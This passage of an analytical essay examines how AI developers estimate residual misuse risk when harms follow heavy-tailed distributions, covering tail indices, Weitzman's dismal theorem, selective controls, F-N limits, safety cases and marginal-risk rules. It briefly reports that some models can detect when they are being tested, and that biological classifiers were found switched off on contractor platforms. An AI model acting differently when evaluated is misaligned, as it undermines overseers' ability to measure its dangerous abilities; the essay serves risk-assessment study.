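| 0.7 | Infinite | 15,600 | 1,560 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 566,000 | 56,600 | 566 |

The capped average grows by a factor of about 19,000 between the top and bottom rows, while the control changes the result by a factor of 100. A developer with the control and an index of 0.5 therefore has a residual risk almost 190 times the inherent risk of a developer with no control and an index of 1.5. The fitted indices for terrorist attacks, epidemics and data breaches span most of this range, so neither end is far-fetched.

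The index matters so much because it determines which attacks contribute most to the average. At 1.5, attacks ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds only a third as much to the average as the one before. At 1.0, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, about 23 deaths. At 0.7, attacks ten times as large are only five times as rare, so each tenfold increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the largest possible attacks add the most.

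The choice of limit matters more when the index is low. Lowering the limit from 8 billion deaths to 8 million leaves the average at 30 if the index is 1.5, but cuts it from 15,600 to 1,940 if the index is 0.7, and from 566,000 to 17,900 if the index is 0.5. If the developer discards outcomes above 8 billion instead of counting them as 8 billion, the average for an index of 0.5 falls by half.

### What fifty attacks would reveal

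Suppose there were a record of 50 catastrophic attacks with AI (none exists) and the true tail index was 0.7. About one attack in 3,200 would kill more than a million people, and those attacks would account for about 95 percent of the capped average. The record would have only a 1.6 percent chance of including one. It would need to cover about 2,200 attacks to have an even chance of including one.

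The other 98.4 percent of possible records greatly understate the average death toll. On average they show about 715 deaths per attack, less than a twentieth of the true figure, and most show fewer. The deadliest of 50 attacks would typically kill about 4,600 people, and the deadliest of 500 about 120,000. The recorded average would therefore tend to rise as the record grew, and analysts could easily conclude that attackers were becoming more dangerous when nothing had changed.

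Fitting a power law to the record works better than averaging it, because every attack gives some information about α. Even so, with 50 attacks the 95 percent interval for α runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. The capped average is 566,000 deaths per attack at the low end of that interval and 690 at the high end, a factor of about 800. With 750 attacks the factor would still be between five and six. These figures assume the best case, that the power law holds exactly up to 8 billion deaths, even though nearly all the attacks used in the fit killed far fewer people.

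Touzet and colleagues recommend that developers keep updating their risk models with incidents, evaluations and red-team results, partly because of heavy tails and sparse data. Updating works reasonably well for estimating the number of attacks. If 50 independent attacks occur in ten years, analysts know the annual rate to within about 30 percent. They learn the average harm much more slowly, because most incidents are small and the large ones, which matter most, are rare.

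Insurers normally deal with unpredictable losses by pooling many of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns that pooling fails if the tail is heavy enough. When one loss can exceed all the others combined, each new policy may add more exposure to catastrophe than its premium can cover. The paper also reports signs that incidents per unit of AI usage are falling while the largest possible loss per incident is rising. It covers accidents as well as misuse, but if both trends hold, a developer that reports only how many incidents it has had could show improvement for years while expected harm increased.

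### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found a more general version of this problem. He considers how much a society should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the distant future. An extra unit is worth most if the future is poor, so the answer depends on how likely very poor futures are and how much the extra unit would be worth in them.

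The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose width is known. Terrible futures become rarer so quickly that the average value of the extra unit is finite.
2. In practice, people have to estimate the width from a finite number of observations. Averaging the bell curve over all the widths that fit the data gives a different curve, the Student-t distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle, but its tails follow a power law.
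3. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the extra unit's value rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power. The value eventually wins, so the average is infinite however many observations there are.

Weitzman makes the average finite by setting a floor under consumption. The height of the floor depends on the value a society places on its survival, much as economists put a value on reducing one person's risk of death. The floor is about 1 percent of current consumption if that value is 100 times current consumption, and about 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, for any finite amount of evidence, the amount worth giving up grows without limit as the assumed value of survival grows.

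The misuse calculation has a similar weakness even if the evidence strongly favours a light tail. Suppose a developer is 99 percent sure that the tail index is 1.5 and gives the remaining 1 percent to an index of 0.5. Its best estimate of the capped average is about 5,700 deaths per attack, compared with 30 if it were certain the index was 1.5. To keep the estimate below 60, the developer would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure that the index was not 0.5. Without a cap on deaths, any chance of an index of 1 or below makes the average infinite.

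William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that analysts should choose their distributions carefully, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the objection in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, which points out that Weitzman's utility function, without a floor, has absurd implications. A society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of impact.

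Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone isn't enough to trigger the theorem. In his simplified version, falls in consumption follow a power law, and the average value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if people are risk-averse enough. With a tail index of 3, the standard coefficient of risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. Weitzman uses 2. Nordhaus estimated an index of about 4.2 from economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, or 2.4 for the very worst declines, and concluded that the tail was not heavy enough for the theorem to apply. But national economies are a fairly loose guide to a warming planet, and the estimate for the worst declines was imprecise.

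This part of the reply is less reassuring about misuse. Expected deaths count every death equally, so calculating them involves no risk aversion, but the result is still unstable when the tail index is near or below 1. Some of the fitted indices for epidemics and data breaches are below 1.

Nordhaus distinguishes a strong form of tail dominance, in which the answer keeps changing as the analyst includes rarer events, from a weak form, in which the answer settles but the tail still affects it a lot. In his building-code example, planners first consider only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. If rarer earthquakes hardly change that distance, the planners can ignore them. In the strong form, the best distance would grow to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000 as they included rarer earthquakes, and would never settle. An upper limit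 on harm rules out the strong form. The misuse calculation has such a limit, so it belongs to the weak form, but with an index of 0.5 the answer settles only when the limit is high enough to include most of humanity.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, readily gives up the infinite estimate, but says that any method of removing it leaves a large number that depends on how the analyst cut off or thinned the tail. He also accepts that most cost-benefit analyses don't have this problem, because the possible losses are limited. For AI misuse, that favours Nordhaus's critique on attacks such as phishing, where each success causes a bounded loss and there are many past losses to study. Weitzman's reply is stronger for contagious pathogens, since the only firm limit on deaths is the number of people alive.

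### When the estimate's own reasoning may be wrong

A developer might hope to avoid the question of severity by showing that a catastrophe is extremely improbable. But a calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

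In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The overall estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

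The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw can be in the background theory, the model built from it, or the calculations. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

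Their main test case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far above the risk the argument was meant to bound. Tegmark and Bostrom later found a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The earlier work had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that survived. Their correction put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw didn't overturn the conclusion.

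The same difficulty came up for the larger collider at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster there. The calculation may be excellent, but nobody can be that sure that the reasoning behind it is correct.

Suppose a developer calculates that its controls leave a one in a million chance each year that someone causes a pandemic with its model's help. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were, the overall chance is about 11 in a million. Making the controls ten times as strong would cut the calculated figure to one in ten million, but the overall chance would only fall to about 10 in a million. In this case, the developer gains more by checking the argument than by strengthening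 the controls.

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment had a flaw of this kind. It left out the company's contractor platforms, where the biological classifiers were off. Testing the classifiers more accurately elsewhere would not have revealed the gap.

The argument applies mainly to small estimates. An expert who forecasts a 1.5 percent annual chance of an epidemic need not worry much about a one-in-a-thousand chance of faulty reasoning, but the argument does affect the smallest figures in quantitative models of misuse. Anterola and colleagues estimate that extra attacks on whole nations add $2.4 million of harm a year. At the success rate of existing attackers, the figure would be $240 million. If there is a 5 percent chance that the higher rate is correct, the estimate rises to about $14 million, six times their figure.

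Allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate as low as one in a billion, because the estimate can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Others object that no argument is ever certain, so allowing for error would leave every activity under suspicion. A second, independent argument reduces this doubt. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. However, two arguments from the same safety team are unlikely to be independent, since they may rest on the same list of threats.

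### Controls that stop the less harmful attacks

So far we have assumed that the control stops the same share of attacks at every level of severity. Real controls probably stop beginners more often than experts, and experts may do much more harm.

Suppose people make 100 attempts, 99 by novices who would each kill 10 people on average and one by an expert who would kill 100,000. The controls stop 99 percent of novices and 20 percent of experts.

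| | Attempts | Attempts that get through | Expected deaths without controls | Expected deaths with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 99 | 0.99 | 990 | 10 |
| Experts | 1 | 0.80 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1.79 | 100,990 | 80,010 |

The controls block 98 percent of attempts but remove only 21 percent of expected harm. A developer that assumed harm falls in proportion to the attempts blocked would estimate the residual at about 1,800 expected deaths, when the correct figure is 80,010.

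The error arises because the controls change who gets through. The average attempt would kill about 1,010 people before the controls, while the average successful attempt kills about 44,700 after them. Srivastava's misuse formula uses the average severity of successful attacks, so it is still correct if the developer re-estimates that severity with the controls in place, but not if the developer keeps the old average.

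In this example, stopping every remaining novice would save 10 lives, while raising the share of experts stopped from 20 to 21 percent would save 1,000. A test suite made up mostly of simple requests would clearly show the first improvement but might miss the second. Safeguards that work by taking time and effort to defeat are also biased toward stopping novices, because they deter impatient attackers first.

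A control can be selective even without two distinct groups. For example, a control might miss 1 percent of attacks that would kill 10 people, with a miss rate that doubles with each tenfold increase in severity. It would then miss 2 percent of attacks that would kill 100 people, about 32 percent of those that would kill a million, and all of those that would kill more than about 44 million. Under the earlier power law, with an index of 0.7 and a limit of 8 billion deaths, the control would still stop 98 percent of attacks, because most attacks are small. But it would remove only about 7 percent of expected harm, because most of that harm comes from the very large attacks it misses.

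Nobody has measured how miss rates vary with severity, and the true pattern could be milder. Some controls might work better against ambitious attacks, since a large project needs more help over a longer time and gives monitors more chances to notice it. A developer can't tell which pattern holds from an overall success rate.

### Comparisons that still hold

If a control cuts attacks by the same proportion at every severity, the developer can compare it with another such control without knowing the shape of the tail. A control that misses 1 percent of attacks leaves a tenth as much expected harm as one that misses 10 percent, whether the average harm per attack is 30 deaths or 566,000. That average appears in both totals and cancels when the developer divides one by the other.

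Nordhaus notes that the dismal theorem does not include any policies. He adds that uncertainty about the tail would cancel out of a cost-benefit comparison if the policy entered the calculation separately from that uncertainty. The tail would also not affect the choice if no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes. The choice between two options can therefore be clear even when the estimate of total harm is very uncertain.

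The cancellation doesn't work for selective controls, or for comparing a control on phishing with one on pathogens, since the two kinds of attack differ in average harm. It also can't be used to decide whether the better control is worth its cost. If one attack would succeed every ten years without controls, moving from a control that misses 10 percent to one that misses 1 percent would save 1.9 lives a year at a tail index of 1.0, and 140 at 0.7. If the stronger control costs 50 million dollars more a year and a society will spend 10 million dollars to save a life, the extra spending would be justified at a tail index of 0.7 but not at 1.0.

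The developer also cannot tell whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a regulator permits 100 expected deaths a year. The control that misses 10 percent leaves 2.15 expected deaths a year if the index is 1.0 but about 156 if it is 0.7. The control that misses 1 percent meets the limit in both cases but leaves 566 expected deaths a year if the index is 0.5. This is a serious problem for Anterola and colleagues' proposal to base misuse thresholds on expected harm. It is less serious for the common cybercrimes that make up most of their total, because past losses give some idea of the average.

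*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. This helps if the amount is close to the harms on record. As the index falls from 1.5 to 0.5, the chance that an attack kills more than 50 people rises from 9 to 45 percent, a factor of five. But the chance that it kills more than a million rises from one in 32 million to one in 316. For the largest catastrophes, then, an exceedance probability is at least as unstable as the average.

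Under Srivastava's framework, the developer would record residual risk as an upper bound or explicitly decline to give one. If it can't rule out an index of 0.5, its controls must stop about 99.8 percent of attacks to meet the limit of 100 deaths. Showing this would take about 1,700 independent trials without a miss, by the rule for clean tests, and the trials would have to represent the attacks that could kill millions.

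## Decision rules that do not depend on one residual score

A developer that can't estimate the tail index precisely can still make a defensible release decision if its rule doesn't depend on the average harm per attack. Nuclear power, aviation and chemical transport have used such rules for decades. Some of these rules work when the tail is heavy, but others fail in the same way as the average.

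### Limits on frequency at each size

An F-N curve plots the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people against N. A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and an activity passes if its curve stays below the limit at every N. To draw the curve, a developer multiplies the number of successful attacks a year by the probability that such an attack kills N or more people, for each N, without having to add up the whole tail.

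Many regulators set two limits, forbidding risks above the upper one and accepting risks below the lower one. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from the transport of dangerous substances. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the UK Health and Safety Commission treated a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million a year as acceptable.

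The table applies this to the power-law example, in which every successful attack kills at least 10 people and controls reduce successful attacks from one every ten years to one every thousand years.

| Tail index | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Yearly chance of more than a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 1 in a million | 1 in 32 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
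| 0.7 | 15.6 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 0.5 | 566 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 316,000 |

Expected deaths vary by a factor of 19,000, but the chance of more than 1,000 deaths varies only by a factor of 100. That chance ranges from the lower of the two UK limits to the upper, so the developer can decide what to do without knowing the index. It should keep reducing the risk as long as the cost is reasonable.

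The advantage disappears at a million deaths, where the chance varies by a factor of 100,000. Suppose the upper limit on that chance falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, reaching 1 in 10 million at a million deaths. The developer then passes if the index is 1.0 and fails if it is 0.7, and no data exist to determine which value is right.

The choice of limit can matter more than the tail. According to the same survey, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment treated a frequency of 1 in a billion as unacceptable for 1,000 deaths at fixed installations and tunnels. The developer fails that limit at every index in the table.

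An extended risk matrix, which some hazardous industries use, approximates an F-N curve in steps. Each band is defined by numbers, and the severity columns continue past the point where an ordinary matrix stops at "catastrophic", for example from 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and then to a million. But a matrix rates scenarios one at a time, so a developer can improve its ratings by splitting one scenario into ten. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. US regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total.

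### Averages of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent. The loss at which those cases begin is the value at risk. For the power law with a minimum of 10 deaths and an index α above 1, the formulas are

value at risk = 10 × 100^(1/α)

average of the worst 1 percent = value at risk × α ÷ (α − 1)

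If the tail index is 1 or less, the average harm across all attacks is infinite. The least harmful 99 percent of attacks contribute only a finite amount to that average, so the average harm of the worst 1 percent must also be infinite.

| Tail index | Value at risk, deaths | Average of the worst 1 percent, no limit | Same, with a limit of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 215 | 646 | 646 |
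| 1.0 | 1,000 | Infinite | 16,900 |
| 0.7 | 7,200 | Infinite | 1.5 million |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | Infinite | 56 million |

Even with the limit, the tail average varies by a factor of about 87,000, so it is less stable than the ordinary average it would replace. It also adds little information when the tail is heavy. At an index of 0.7, the worst 1 percent of attacks account for about 99 percent of the overall average, so the tail average is about 99 times the overall average. Value at risk is steadier, but it doesn't measure how bad the worst cases get.

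Srivastava allows a tail average only where "a defensible loss distribution exists". Card fraud probably meets that condition because banks have records of many losses, but attacks with contagious pathogens do not meet it.

### Stress scenarios

Where no such distribution exists, Srivastava proposes describing a severe but plausible scenario, listing its assumptions, and working out the loss without assigning a probability. His untested R-BED framework keeps this stressed loss separate from the expected loss and the tail loss, so a low expected loss cannot make up for a missing stress test. The framework requires at least one scenario for each severe or irreversible consequence. Without one, the claim that the system can tolerate stress stays "unresolved", and an unresolved claim about such a consequence rules out full authorization.

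For misuse, a scenario might start with a software error that turns off the biological classifiers on one access channel for six weeks. A group that includes a trained microbiologist discovers this on the first day. The developer then works out how many answers the group would get, whether monitoring would notice, and how quickly staff could cut off access. It might report the results as follows:

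- **Expected:** between 0.03 and 566 deaths a year, depending on the tail index.
- **Stressed:** the group gets help for 19 days before staff notice, and the resulting attack kills 4,000 people.
- **Extreme:** no figure, because the developer has no defensible distribution.

The stressed figure doesn't depend on a tail index, and the developer can use the 19 days to identify something to fix. But someone has to choose the scenario, and a developer could choose one it knows it can handle. Srivastava tests whether the system and the organization can withstand the loss, which works best when the organization bears the loss. A company might well survive an outbreak that killed 4,000 members of the public. Regulators or outside experts would therefore be better placed to write the scenarios.

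### Risk limits behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example by capping the increase in the chance of a given amount of damage. It then models how AI capabilities could lead to harm and sets the threshold at the capability level where the risk would exceed the limit. The company relies mainly on this threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

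Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and ten groups try each year. If the tail index is 1.5, one successful attack in 1,000 kills that many, so the company can tolerate a success rate of 1 percent per group. If the index is 0.5, one in ten does, and the tolerable rate is 0.01 percent. The threshold still differs a hundredfold between the two indices, but the company has to settle on an index only when it sets the threshold, which it can do before a release date is at stake.

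Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. The same limit in deaths or dollars can apply to both weapons and cyberattacks, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one area than another. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. However, companies have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the result. The period a limit covers also matters, because a limit for harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

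They relied on capability thresholds mainly because capability tests were much less uncertain than risk estimates. They therefore wanted risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

That reason is weaker in late 2026 than it was in 2024. Models now score near the top on many of the older tests, some can detect when they are being tested, and developers increasingly report that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Researchers have also published quantitative models of cyberattacks, although the results can differ tenfold depending on which experts supply the estimates.

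The recommendation still seems right for pathogens, where risk estimates remain very poor. It is less convincing for common cybercrime, where estimates can be checked against past losses. It also helps little once a model has crossed the highest threshold, because the decision then depends on how well the safeguards work. At that point a developer has to compare the remaining risk with a limit directly, however uncertain the estimate. Koessler and colleagues expected risk limits to play a larger role as estimates improved, but developers may have to rely on them sooner because the tests are becoming less useful.

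### Tiers and margins under the EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses a version of this approach. A company that signs the code must define and justify risk tiers, describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It does not have to state its limits as a probability or a death toll. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

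Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act without following the Code of Practice, but enforcement of the underlying rules begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a compliant document might contain. It defines its tiers by capability, and every risk has at least one tier beyond what the company's models can do today. A model reaches the sample cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company must be able to protect the weights from most malicious attackers before it develops such a model, and must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities before it releases the model. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough.

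The company also applies a safety margin that grows with its uncertainty. For example, if its tests could underestimate a model's ability by a quarter, it might treat a model that solves 40 percent of the challenges as if it had reached the 50 percent tier. This margin can cover errors in measuring ability, but not the uncertainty about how many people a successful attack would kill, which may be thousands of times larger. The company would have to set the tier itself low enough to allow for that uncertainty.

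Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, prefer tiers based on expected harm, with capability tiers as a last resort. If the error bars on expected harm are too wide, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, where the top tier is a harmful scenario that fully comes true and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. Under a heavy tail, estimates of expected harm could place the same model in almost any tier, so scenario tiers would be used for pathogens, while expected harm could still be used for common cybercrime.

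### Safety cases

A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence in one argument. Google DeepMind uses one to inform its residual risk assessment for any model that reaches a critical capability level. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators must list the potential hazards, show that they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and update the case when they change the plant. The nuclear regulator reviews each case.

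In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers and the researchers who advise them have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model just before release. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They also criticize one published example that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. A case like that can become "paper safety", a document that only approves what the company already intended to do.

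The criticism seems fair for misuse. Developers decide what training data to filter, which abilities to strengthen and which access channels to build long before release, and a case that begins with the final tests comes too late to change those decisions. But Feakins and colleagues mainly review published research and sample arguments, and developers may do more internally.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a case for safety harms people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

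Outside review can expose the bad reasoning that worries Greenblatt. METR, which had access to some non-public material, reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research and found significant problems with the argument's overall rigor and with how Anthropic interpreted some of its evidence. More testing might not have revealed these problems.

A heavy tail limits what any safety case can establish. If a safety case has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, it can't show that the chance of a pandemic is one in a billion. It can more realistically support a claim about a mechanism, for example that the model gives no useful help with contagious pathogens through any channel. Testers can try to refute that claim without knowing how many people an attack would kill.

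### Limiting exposure or limiting damage

Staged release gives a model to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. If would-be attackers are spread evenly among users, a release to 1 percent of users cuts attempts by 99 percent. In the power-law example, this lowers the range of expected deaths from 0.03–566 a year to 0.0003–5.7 a year, but the relative uncertainty stays the same.

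Limiting the damage an attack can do narrows the range of estimates for the average death toll. Suppose something reliably prevented any attack from killing more than 10,000 people. The average attack would then kill about 29 people if the tail index were 1.5 and 620 if it were 0.5. These estimates differ by a factor of 21, compared with 19,000 without the limit.

For cyberattacks, a developer might restrict an AI agent to a list of approved targets or to a few machines a day. For biology, it could refuse all help with contagious pathogens while answering questions about other biological agents. Vaccines and fast detection of outbreaks would also limit the damage, though governments control most of these. The limit has to be very reliable, because if it failed even once in a hundred attacks, the average death toll at an index of 0.5 would rise from 620 to about 6,300.

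Srivastava makes a similar distinction in his rules for restricted release. A restriction must state its scope, its duration, who gets access and how much exposure it allows. If a severe consequence remains unresolved, the developer must also name a proven control outside the model that stops that particular route to harm. Limiting access to 5 percent of users would not meet this requirement.

Google DeepMind is more permissive about small releases. It may skip the critical capability assessment when releasing a model to a few trusted testers if its governance staff accept the residual risk. This applies even to a model that has reached a critical level, though that release also needs a safety case. The policy is sensible if the testers are trustworthy and their accounts are secure. If harms are heavy-tailed, however, one stolen account could matter more than the size of the group.

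### What each developer adds

All these rules need a baseline. For marginal risk, it is the harm to expect if the developer doesn't release its model.

Ten developers can each pass a marginal test, which limits the risk each one adds, while their combined risk is still too high. Suppose a society will not tolerate a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, and it allows each developer to add 1 in 50,000. If all ten add that much through different attackers, the total is about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.

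Suppose instead that all the attackers could use any of the ten models, and that together the models lead to 100 expected deaths a year. If one developer withdraws its model, the attackers switch to another and expected deaths stay at 100, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. The ten marginal risks therefore add up to zero, even though withdrawing all ten models would prevent 100 expected deaths a year.

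A moving baseline can also hide growth in risk. If a rule allows each release to raise the risk by up to 10 percent over what is already available, ten releases in a row could all pass and together multiply the risk by about 2.6. For a related reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms. A 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

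There is still a good case for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody and deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing problem such as cybercrime, since no developer is responsible for all of it. METR's EU-based example applies the same logic to theft. Its strong security requirements don't cover a model less capable than one anybody can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

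The argument is weaker when the rival model is only roughly similar, since a small advantage may be what a persistent group needs. The comparison can also go out of date, because a rival might improve its safeguards a month later and leave the new release as the easiest model to misuse. If the new release's weights are public, nobody can recall them.

Google DeepMind treats rivals' weak safeguards as a reason in favour of releasing its own models, but it also recognises that some protections work for society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. Judging releases by their marginal risk weakens each company's incentive to adopt these protections.

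Anthropic rates both its marginal risk and what it calls "absolute" risk, the industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. The August report also includes both, which thezvi welcomes. The absolute rating is a useful check because a developer cannot lower it by pointing to a careless rival. In the example of the ten interchangeable models, the absolute figure would be 100 deaths and the marginal figure zero. The actual total could be much higher than the absolute figure if some rivals have worse safeguards.

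Anthropic also argues that its continued work passes a societal cost-benefit test, because the work keeps the company able to do beneficial things. Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could say the same, so the argument can't show that the industry as a whole passes.

A reasonable acceptance rule would require a release to pass both of Anthropic's tests, with a fixed limit for each. The marginal test shows whether the release increases risk, and the industry-wide test shows whether its safeguards would be good enough if every developer used them. Neither test can keep the actual total risk within bounds, because no developer controls its rivals. Caputo and colleagues stress that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively, and that governments need to see how much each one contributes. Behrens and Özcan explain that in the nuclear industry, national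 regulators decide what risk is acceptable and every operator in the country follows the same rules. A government could similarly set a limit on the total risk from AI misuse and divide it among developers, although it would first need good enough estimates of that risk.

### Does guarding against extremes forbid everything?

If any chance of an extreme catastrophe were unacceptable, no developer could release anything, and universities would have to stop teaching microbiology. Feakins and colleagues recognise that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity in an ordinary risk assessment infinite. They respond with the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which lets a developer proceed once the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

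ALARP still requires a finite severity, because no cost could be disproportionate to avoiding an infinite harm. Counting deaths among people alive today gives a finite figure. A one in a trillion yearly chance of killing all 8 billion of them amounts to 0.008 expected deaths a year, which few people would spend much to avoid. Including future generations would make the figure much higher, and a developer that did so would have to say how much weight it gave them.

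Frequency limits avoid infinite severity differently, by always permitting some chance of disaster. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, even the strictest limit for 1,000 deaths allows a frequency of 1 in 100 billion a year. It is hard for AI developers to show that they meet such a limit. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data do not permit a complete assessment, but also requires assessment and mitigation to be proportionate to the risk. A company can follow both principles by restricting the abilities that create the extreme risk and releasing the rest of the model.

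Refusing to release a model can have extreme outcomes too, such as a pandemic that lasts longer because researchers lacked a tool that would have sped up a vaccine. Caputo and colleagues want developers to consider benefits alongside risks, but think nobody can yet measure them well enough to compare them reliably. Shipping regulators solved a similar problem by adopting aviation's acceptable ratio of risk to benefit and using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect gains such as scientific discoveries.

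The objection therefore does not hold in general, but it has some merit for help with contagious pathogens. The possible harm from such help is so large, and the estimates of it so wide, that a cautious rule will also turn away scientists with good reasons to ask. Developers can reduce this problem by vetting those scientists and giving them access, but each exemption creates another account that an attacker could steal.
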